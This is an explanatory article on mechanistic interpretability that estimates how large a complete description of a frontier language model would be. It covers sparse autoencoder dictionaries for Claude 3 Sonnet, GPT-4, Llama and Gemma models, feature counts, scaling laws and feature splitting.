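# How large would a complete mechanistic description of a frontier AI model be?

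## What a complete description would have to contain

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by finding the parts they compute with and explaining in words how those parts produce the output. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has yielded explanations of single behaviours and long lists of concepts that particular models represent. No one has published an agreed estimate of how long a complete description of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) would be. The length depends first on what "complete" means, because the term has several meanings, and the descriptions they require differ in size by many orders of magnitude.

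### What a language model computes

A language model reads text and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, or a punctuation mark. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, a layer contains two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks process the information at a single position (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

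An MLP block multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (in the simplest version, called ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

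The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate results are its activations, which change with each text. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can recompute any probability the model assigns, so in that sense a file containing both is already a complete description of the model.

A reader can't learn how the model works from the file, because no programmer wrote the weights in it. Training adjusted them all together in small steps to improve the model's predictions, and no weight has a meaning apart from the others. An overview on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, compares models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerge without anyone programming them.

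Size is not the main obstacle. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained a single-layer transformer with vectors 128 numbers long and one MLP block of 512 neurons. Leaving aside a few constants, that block has 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 weights, which would fill a book of about 260 pages at 500 weights to the page. The paper still calls a network of this kind "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

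### Features and superposition

Neurons are a poor unit for a description, even though they look like the natural one. One of the 512 neurons in that small model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A list of 512 such entries would be short but nearly useless.

Researchers therefore describe models in terms of features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that they take to represent one concept or one step of a computation. A direction can involve many neurons, and there can be more features than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. Because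 these directions are not fully perpendicular, features interfere with each other, and when one is active, others appear slightly active too. If most features are rare, few are active at the same time, so there is little interference.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a network that must represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When they were mostly zero, it learned to store more of them in the same two dimensions, and the ReLU filtered out much of the interference.

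A model's architecture does not show how many features the model has. Researchers have not even agreed on what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to write a satisfactory definition and worked with three candidates.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. The dictionary is the full list of features that the method extracts. Let $x$ be the activations of the MLP block on one token. The autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues first calculates how active each feature is, and then adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

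$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length one; $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this token; $w_i$ and $c_i$ are the numbers that detect it; $b$ is a constant offset; and $m$ is the size of the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these except $m$ to minimise a loss with two parts:

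$$L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \Big( \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x) \Big)$$

The first part is the squared error between the true activations and the reconstructed ones. The second penalizes feature activity, so that the autoencoder learns to represent each token with few features. The researcher chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

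The researcher also picks $m$, the number of features in the dictionary, so when a paper reports training a dictionary of several million features, the researcher chose that number. The experiment measures how many of those features ever become active and how much error remains.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model, and studied one of 4,096 features most closely. Of those features, 168 were dead, meaning they never became active on 100 million examples. The team set aside another 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The rest were far easier to interpret than neurons. One of the researchers scored samples from 162 features and neurons on a scale that ran to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the features and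 0 for the neurons, where a zero meant he could not form a hypothesis. The sample was small because the scoring was slow.

The number of features, however, did not settle as the dictionaries grew. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, one mostly for letters, one for digits and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Because larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features, "Towards Monosemanticity" concludes that they had not captured every feature of even this model. It suggests that a small dictionary may serve as a summary of a larger one. It also allows that the "correct number" of features may not be well defined, for instance if some concepts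 form continuous families that no finite list of directions captures.

A dictionary does not compress the model either. Each feature in this experiment takes 1,024 numbers to specify, 512 to detect it and 512 for its direction, so the 4,096-feature dictionary holds 32 times as many numbers as the MLP block it describes. The largest dictionary holds about a thousand times as many. The only gain is that the entries are interpretable, so a reader would look at labels and examples instead of vectors.

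### Circuits and attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how they work together. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed other features that raise the probability of that word's initial in the correct position.

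Their main tool is the attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and how they affect one another and one predicted token. It also includes nodes for the prompt's tokens and error nodes for whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. The method calculates these effects with attention fixed at the pattern the model used on that prompt, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says these graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

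### Three things "exhaustive" can mean

Suppose a toy model has exactly 1,000 features, and that someone has found them all.

An exhaustive description could be a list of every feature, which here means 1,000 entries. Elhage and colleagues explain that a researcher with such a list could make claims about all of a model's features, and so argue that the model lacks some harmful mechanism, even one nobody thought to look for. But they add that a model that represents the world will have features for deceit, because the world contains deceit. The useful claim would be that those features take no part in certain circuits, and a list of features cannot support that claim.

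A complete description would have to map every interaction between features. With 1,000 features there are 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, ordered pairs. At least half of these can be ruled out because, within one pass through the model, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strengths of such connections, which they call global weights because they hold for every prompt. For the direct path between two features, the weight measures how closely the direction one feature writes lines up with the direction the other reads.

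Most of these weights are not zero, because all features read from and write to the same running vector, which gives practically every pair some connection. Some of the strong connections join features that are never active together, so they never affect an output. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active at once removed much of this clutter, but the correction reportedly relies heavily on those co-activation statistics and handles inhibition badly. Narrowing the subject worked better. On two-digit addition alone, 2,931 features of the 18-layer model were prominent, which still makes about 8.6 million ordered pairs before accounting for the order of the layers.

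A map of feature pairs may also be incomplete. Bricken and colleagues remark that an attention head largely computes functions of two inputs and one output. A map that also covered those functions would need entries for triples of features, and 1,000 features can form up to a billion triples.

The third possible meaning is an explanation of every output on every prompt, with one attribution graph per predicted token. The number of features then no longer limits the description's size. A 500-token page needs 500 graphs. If the toy model had a vocabulary of only 50 tokens, there would be about 10¹⁷ possible ten-token prompts, most of them gibberish, and each would need its own graph.

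| What "exhaustive" covers | Size for 1,000 features | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature | 1,000 entries | The number of features |
| Every interaction between two features | Up to 1,000,000 ordered pairs | The square of the number of features |
| Every output on every prompt | One graph per predicted token | The amount of text |

These accounts overlap. With an exact map that included attention, a computer could draw any attribution graph on demand, so the endless collection of graphs would add little to the map and the prompts. A person who had the map might still need to see the graph for a particular output to understand it. The number of features and circuits would remain a problem even with perfect tools for extracting features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to one of Anthropic's commercial models,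 lists it as a problem in its own right.

### The error one tolerates

These sizes mean little without a stated level of error. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP block's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the block's contribution to prediction survived. A dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of that contribution, and one of 131,072 preserved 94.5%. Using 32 times as many features therefore cut the missing share by a factor of a little under four. Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain in performance to require more features than the last. In a model with many layers, the map of interactions would grow the most, because 32 times as many features make about a thousand times as many pairs.

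The size of a graph also depends on how complete we require it to be. An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. They then score the pruned graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58, one of 55 scored 0.70, one of 137 scored 0.83 and one of 236 scored 0.87.

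Both measures overstate the quality of a written description, because they test the dictionary's numbers, while a reader would get words. Bricken and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which a language model predicts each feature's activations from its written explanation alone, and these predictions replace the real activations. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens, and a proper evaluation would need many passages.

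## The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet: from one million to 34 million features

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues took the method that had worked on a one-layer research model and applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, in the version customers were using. Anthropic's announcement called this the first detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model. The study produced the first count of features for such a model, and several later estimates start from its figures. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, and *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by its chief executive Dario Amodei, says its researchers had moved on from features to circuits by 2025.

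### One layer, three dictionaries

The team trained their sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, at a single point halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream is shorter than an MLP block's list of neurons, so training on it takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so an autoencoder is more likely to capture a feature whole when the model has spread it across several layers.

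They trained dictionaries of three sizes and checked each for dead entries on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Entries | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues report the 12 million figure; the other two figures in the last column are calculated. The largest dictionary has eight times as many entries as the middle one but only a little over four times as many alive features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

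Some of the dead entries may just be rare. A feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has roughly a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million, if its activations are independent. The count of 12 million features therefore includes only those common enough to show up in that sample, and a much larger dictionary would need a much larger sample to distinguish rare entries from useless ones.

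In all three dictionaries fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. For the largest, that is at most one alive feature in 40,000. From these few the autoencoder rebuilt the residual stream well enough to explain at least 65% of its variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2} \;\ge\; 0.65$$

Here $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are again the true and rebuilt vectors, and $\bar{x}$ is the average vector. The rebuilt vectors therefore missed up to 35% of the variation. This figure isn't comparable to the 79% for the 4,096-feature dictionary of the one-layer model, because Bricken and colleagues measured the effect on the model's predictions and this formula measures only the activations.

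Many features were very specific. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model's output and isn't only correlated with the topic.

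A label like this still leaves out a lot. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations of the bridge feature. The strong activations fitted the label, but the weak ones often did not. AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that by this same rating the text at a median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The entry "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature at its strongest, and a complete entry would also have to cover the weak activations or show that they don't matter.

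### Looking for the London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues then checked which concepts the dictionaries lacked. They gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the name of a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to. A person then judged whether any explanation gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. An explanation like "physicists of the mid-20th century, such as Feynman" failed, but one that said "especially Feynman" barely passed.

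Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest had clear gaps. When asked, Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, leaving about 13 with no feature that the test detected.

The test may miss some features. A borough feature that ranked sixth in activation, or one that Sonnet explained badly, would count as absent. In another experiment from the same study, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for California had one of the largest effects on the answer but ranked only 97th by activation across the prompt. That ranking covered a whole sentence, while the borough test covered one token, so the borough test probably misses far fewer features than this example suggests. It still seems unlikely that the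 test missed features for all 13 boroughs it counted as absent.

### The frequency rule

Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often its name came up in text. Templeton and colleagues tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, using only concepts that a single unambiguous word can name. They counted how often each word occurred in text resembling the autoencoder's training data. The counts were crude (the one for the metal "lead" includes every use of the verb). Even so, elements named often almost always had a feature while those named rarely did not, and concepts began to have features at about the same word frequency in all four groups.

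Let $p$ be a concept's frequency, in mentions per token, and $N$ the number of alive features. For each dictionary the researchers found the frequency $p_{1/2}$ above which a concept was more likely than not to have a feature. In all three cases it was slightly below one over the number of alive features:

$$p_{1/2} \lesssim \frac{1}{N}$$

A concept thus had an even chance of having a feature in the 1M dictionary if it appeared slightly less than once in a million tokens, and in the 34M dictionary if it appeared slightly less than once in 12 million. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by $N$, the number of alive features, the three curves of coverage against frequency nearly coincided. Coverage therefore depends on the number of alive features rather than the nominal size of the dictionary.

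The same rule gives the dictionary size needed to represent concepts of a given frequency. About half of the concepts that occur once in a billion tokens ($p = 10^{-9}$) would have their own feature when the number of alive features, $N$, is close to $1/p$, or one billion. That is about 83 times as many alive features as the largest Sonnet dictionary had. If 65% of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the new one would need nearly three billion features in total.

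The computation needed for training grows faster than the number of features, $N$. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder must see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training text has to grow in proportion to $N$. Computation grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would grow with $N^2$. Going from 12 million alive features to a billion would then take about 83² ≈ 6,900 times the computation, though this figure is calculated from their assumption and nobody has tested it. Their experiments on how to divide a computing budget between features and training steps suggest slightly slower growth, since the best number of steps rose somewhat more slowly than the best number of features.

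In a footnote, *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a link, which it calls speculative, to Zipf's law. This is an empirical regularity, found in words and many other things, in which the $n$-th most common item is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. Suppose that concepts follow the law and that a dictionary picks them up in order of frequency. The last of its $N$ features then stands for a concept with frequency $p_1/N$, where $p_1$ is the frequency of the most common concept. A dictionary ten times as large reaches concepts ten times as rare, which is how the Sonnet dictionaries behaved. If the link holds, a complete list would be hard to reach, because the curve has no natural end and the dictionary must grow in proportion to the rarity of the concepts it covers.

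### What the rule may really measure

The rule is based on three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and a billion features is far outside the range they covered. The text used to train the autoencoders also closely resembled the text used to train Sonnet, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the first or the second determines whether it gets a feature.

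Later work shows that what a dictionary covers depends heavily on the data used to train it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained one copy further on general web text and another on 13.9 million tokens from the same web text, selected for their resemblance to physics papers. The physics copy covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers. A token counted as covered if it was among the ten that some feature most strongly promotes, which is a looser standard than having a feature for the concept itself. A commenter on AIZI's post reported a more extreme case, a dictionary trained only on chess data from a model tuned for chess, in which every feature was about chess.

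The same dependence appears in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a dictionary with no feature for birds with purple underparts, because very few of the photographs showed one. The study also suggests that coverage tests can overrate large dictionaries. Its scores for how well features match concepts rose steadily as dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 entries, even for untrained dictionaries, because more entries give more chances of a lucky match. The Sonnet results are less vulnerable to this problem because a person had to find the concept in a written explanation.

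Training a dictionary on text about a single subject therefore avoids the need for a billion features when only that subject matters. It helps much less with a complete description, which would require separate dictionaries for physics, the streets of London and everything else the model knows. The total number of features would again be large.

The other doubt is whether a concept without its own feature is missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues stress that the concept may still be present in the reconstruction, because several general features can specify it together. In their example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to specify New York City. The dictionary may represent the missing boroughs in the same way.

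Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes, offers some evidence that several features can collectively represent one broad topic. To measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 passages of 128 tokens each for their relevance to each of four concepts, then checked whether the corresponding feature was active. The features did not match the concepts perfectly, and the researchers were unsure whether collective representation explained all the mismatches. The experiment failed for the Golden Gate Bridge because the passages, about 20 million tokens in all, did not mention the bridge often enough to test.

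The rule implies that a dictionary needs a billion features to give a once-in-a-billion concept its own feature. A smaller dictionary might hold the same information in combinations of features. But to learn what the model represents about one borough, a reader would have to work out the combination, and nobody has counted how many such combinations a model uses.

### The researchers' verdict

Templeton and colleagues did not estimate how many features Sonnet has. They did not believe they had found anywhere near all of them, even in the one layer they studied, and did not know how they would recognise a complete set. They thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". Finding all the features in all the layers with their methods would take much more computation than training the model did, which they called untenable. They proposed autoencoders that need less computation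 and ones that learn rare features from less data.

Covering every layer would multiply the work by a large factor. Anthropic has not published how many layers Sonnet has. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) assumed 100 as a very rough figure and imagined repeating the whole project for each layer. He expected the results to look very similar from layer to layer, with subtle shifts in meaning, so a hundred times the work might not give a hundred times as many distinct concepts.

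Besides the problem of computation, the team had already run into what researchers sometimes call the scalability problem, which is that there are too many features and circuits to inspect. A person spending one minute on each of the 12 million alive features would need about 100 working years. The team instead searched for interesting features by running targeted prompts and looking at the neighbours of features they already knew. They hoped automated explanations and larger-scale structure among the features would help, but they had not solved the problem.

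In Anthropic's July notes, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company, tried to put a lower bound on the number of features the dictionary was missing. He started from 13 million features, slightly more than the 12 million in the May paper. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumed there were at least a hundred such places in each neighbourhood, and concluded that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the team had found, and probably more, which comes to at least 1.3 billion. His estimate assumes that the ratio of obscure details to well-known ones is similar in the rest of the model's knowledge. It also assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, though the model might instead represent a shop with a combination of general features.

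Olah compared these unseen features to dark matter. He thought they might be the vast majority of features, though individually less important because they so rarely matter, and that it may be impossible to find features rarer than some level without a breakthrough. If he is right, current methods can't produce an exhaustive list, and anyone describing a model has to state how rare a concept must be to be left out.

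Amodei gives a similar number, without a derivation. He writes that there may be a billion or more concepts "in even a small model" and that larger models are more complicated still. He also says that over 30 million features were found in Sonnet, which is the size of the largest dictionary with its dead entries included.

### Guesses from the model's width

Outsiders have asked how many features a model of Sonnet's size could hold, but Anthropic has never published that size. AIZI first assumed that Sonnet has the same width as GPT-3, about 12,000 numbers in the residual stream. At that width, the largest dictionary has about 2,800 features for each number in the residual stream. For an upper bound, he assumed a trillion parameters and a width of 30,000.

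The commenters under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* thought Sonnet was probably closer to Llama 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. They offered three rough calculations. The first assumes that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its width. The second assumes that the dictionary needs about as many parameters as the model, so the number of features is the model's parameter count divided by its width. The third is based on memorised information. A model of that size might store 6 billion bits, which would make 500 million features if each one stands for 12 bits. The right-hand column below repeats the calculations for AIZI's upper bound, assuming that memorised bits grow in proportion to parameters.

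| Calculation | 70 billion parameters, width 8,192 | 1 trillion parameters, width 30,000 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters divided by width | 8.5 million | 33 million |
| Width squared | 67 million | 900 million |
| Memorised bits divided by 12 | 500 million | about 7 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 800, and much of that spread comes from uncertainty about the model's size. The commenters also did not distinguish the features of one layer from those of the whole model. The commenter who proposed 500 million doubted that sparse autoencoders would work at all with features that rare.

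The lowest figure is doubtful because the largest dictionary had about 12 million alive features in a single layer. Perhaps Sonnet is larger than Llama 70B, or the calculation is wrong. The 12 million entries may also represent fewer separate features, since a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest.

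## Dictionaries for GPT-4 and for every layer of open models: does the count settle?

Templeton and colleagues kept finding new features as their dictionaries grew, and they stopped at 34 million entries for one layer of Sonnet. If a layer has a definite number of features, new ones should stop appearing once the dictionary is large enough. OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 a few weeks after the Sonnet study, and teams in Shanghai and at Google DeepMind then trained dictionaries for every layer of smaller open models. None of them reached a size at which the count stopped growing, and some of their results suggest that no such size exists.

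### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They used the residual stream at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. They expected this layer to contain many features not yet specialized for predicting the next token.

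Their autoencoder keeps the $k$ most active features on each token and sets all others to zero. Because the researcher chooses the number of active features directly, training needs no penalty on feature activity and only has to reduce the reconstruction error.

Only 7% of the features were dead, by the same test as in the Sonnet study. That leaves about 15 million alive, more than the 12 million in Sonnet's largest dictionary, which had twice as many entries. Gao and colleagues kept most features alive by starting each feature's detector as a copy of its output direction and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Without such measures, up to 90% of the features died in their tests. The 65% of dead entries in Sonnet's largest dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the layer had few concepts left to find.

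The team also trained many smaller dictionaries and fitted a formula to their errors. With $n$ features in the dictionary and $k$ active on each token, the error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $1-L$ is the share of variance explained, the same measure used for the Sonnet dictionaries. The formula describes autoencoders trained until they stop improving, and it holds only while $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation vector.

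The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term, which Gao and colleagues call the irreducible loss, does not contain $n$. The values in the table are all calculated from the formula, with 128 active features per token, and the last row is far beyond the dictionary sizes the team tested.

| Features in the dictionary | Error that shrinks with size | Irreducible error | Total |
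|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |
| 1 billion | 0.022 | 0.177 | 0.199 |

At 16 million features, about three-quarters of the remaining error is a floor that a larger dictionary cannot lower. Doubling the dictionary removes about 14% of the rest. Cutting the rest to a tenth would take a dictionary about 34,000 times larger, with some 570 billion features, and the total error would still be about 0.18. Raising $k$, the number of active features, lowers the floor, but only by about 6% per doubling.

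Gao and colleagues inferred the floor from the shape of a curve. They did not expect one at first, but included it because it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. If the remainder is noise, a list of features could be complete and still leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. But if it is another kind of structure, no list of directions of reasonable length will capture it.

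The team then tested how much the missing part matters to the model. They replaced GPT-4's activations at that one layer with the reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A more common measure compares the drop in prediction quality with the drop caused by setting the activations to zero, and the same dictionary scores 98.2% on it. Gao and colleagues distrust this higher number because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

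Within the GPT-4 family, with $k$ fixed at 32, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A count for GPT-4, a 2023 model, is therefore probably too low for a larger successor held to the same standard.

Larger dictionaries also needed more training text, though the amount of text grew more slowly than the dictionary. For GPT-4, the number of tokens rose roughly as $n^{0.65}$. At that rate, going from 16 million features to a billion would take about 14 times the tokens and 850 times the computation. The square law from the Sonnet study gives about 3,600 times the computation. Gao and colleagues warn that their trend must break at some point, because it leaves each feature with fewer examples to learn from as the dictionary grows.

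Even zero error would not show that a dictionary is right, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token, by having an entry for every possible activation vector.

### Dictionaries for every layer

The GPT-4 and Sonnet dictionaries each cover one layer, and dictionaries for every layer exist only for smaller models. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at four places in each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. Three of the places are the residual stream, the attention block's output and the MLP block's output. At the fourth they trained a transcoder, which predicts the MLP block's output from its input. Each place got one dictionary of 32,768 features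 and another of 131,072, which makes 256 dictionaries in total.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release from Google DeepMind, includes more than 400 dictionaries. They cover every layer of two open models, with about 2.6 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. There are more than 2,000 dictionaries if you count versions that differ only in how many features are active at once. The main release has over 30 million features.

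For the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion activation vectors from one place in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes. The project saved about 20 pebibytes (20,000 tebibytes) of activations in total, and keeping them for a few months was still cheaper than computing them again. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 15% of the 9-billion-parameter model's, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

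Templeton and colleagues warned that a full set of features would take much more compute than the model itself. The Gemma dictionaries took less, but they had a different goal. They cover every layer, mostly with 16,000 to 131,000 features each, a hundredth or less of the number already found in Sonnet's middle layer.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes autoencoders trained at three places in every layer, with two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity, and transcoders with two variants of each combination of size and sparsity. That comes to 20 dictionaries per layer (12 autoencoders and 8 transcoders), not counting the extra ones for selected layers. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over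 a trillion parameters.

| Suite | Dictionaries | Features | Dictionary parameters | Parameters of the models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 256 | 21 million (arithmetic) | 172 billion (arithmetic) | 8 billion | 21 |
| Gemma Scope | over 400 | over 30 million | hundreds of billions | about 12 billion | 17 or more |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 20 per layer, plus extras | 2.8 million per layer (arithmetic) | over 1 trillion | 44 billion | 23 or more |

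The ratios are simple arithmetic, and they are inflated because all three suites contain several dictionaries for the same activations. The Gemma Scope row counts only the two models with full coverage. Gemma Scope 2 also has dictionaries for the versions of each model that Google trained further to follow instructions, and counting those versions as separate models lowers its ratio to 11.

A fairer comparison takes one dictionary per layer. Each feature takes $2d$ numbers, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector, so a model with $P$ parameters has fewer numbers than its dictionaries as soon as they contain more than

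$$N = \frac{P}{2d}$$

features. For Llama 3.1 8B, with $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 980,000 features, or roughly 30,000 per layer. The smallest dictionaries in Llama Scope, on the residual stream alone, already pass that point. With the larger ones, still on the residual stream alone, the description is about four times the size of the model.

Dictionaries that connect layers are larger still. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate output direction for its own layer and every later one, so with a fixed number of features per layer, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models. Anthropic has trained one with 30 million features for a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

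### How many of these features are the same?

The totals in the table overstate the number of distinct concepts. Lieberum and colleagues say that many of their 30 million features probably overlap, because neighbouring layers pass on much of the same information and the sites within a layer are related.

McDougall and colleagues ran into this overlap when they built dictionaries spanning several layers. They first combined features from single-layer dictionaries, but many of these represented roughly the same concept at different depths. They then went through the layers in order and, for each feature they picked, removed the most similar ones from later layers. This covered more concepts with the same number of features. No one yet knows how much such a procedure would shrink a complete list, and McDougall and colleagues describe matching features across layers as an open problem.

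It is similarly unclear what a larger dictionary adds within a single layer. One feature can become several, as the base64 feature of the one-layer model did. Researchers call this feature splitting. The new features may reflect distinctions the model uses, but the training method alone may also produce them.

Suppose a layer has one feature for the colour red and another for cars, and that red cars are common in the text. A small dictionary needs both features to represent a red car. A larger one can add a feature for "red car" and get the same accuracy with one active feature instead of two. Training favours having few active features, so it can favour adding this one even if the model has no separate concept of a red car. With 1,000 basic features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so a dictionary could grow for a long time without finding anything new. Lieberum and colleagues consider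 it plausible that their larger dictionaries contain some combined features of this kind, and researchers have seen them appear in toy models.

In a counterexample from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues looked up a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collected its nearest neighbours: six in each of two small dictionaries and 24 in a large one. The large dictionary had a feature that fired only on Brexit, while the closest match in the small ones was a general feature for historical movements. They conclude that larger dictionaries do find new features.

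Their example could also count as splitting, with Brexit as one piece of "historical movements". Both seem to happen in the same group. Of the 36 features they collected, GPT-4o labelled four "COVID-19" and another "Coronavirus". Since these five came from three dictionaries, at least one dictionary must have had two or more. Features that share a dictionary may track different kinds of text about the pandemic, but the labels don't show how they differ.

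### The twelve prompts ending in "during"

Feature splitting also affects what a reader can learn from any one entry. Ameisen and colleagues often found features that make a model say a particular word, and gave them labels like "say 'during'". To test whether a single feature makes the model say "during", they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each feature fired on only some of them. Features in larger dictionaries seemed less general.

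A reader of the dictionary would therefore find many entries for saying "during" instead of a single general one. Each might cover a different kind of sentence that calls for the word, and the reader would have to work out that they belong together. In smaller dictionaries, the features are more general but capture less of the model's computation. The researchers usually grouped related features by hand, which was laborious and probably lost information.

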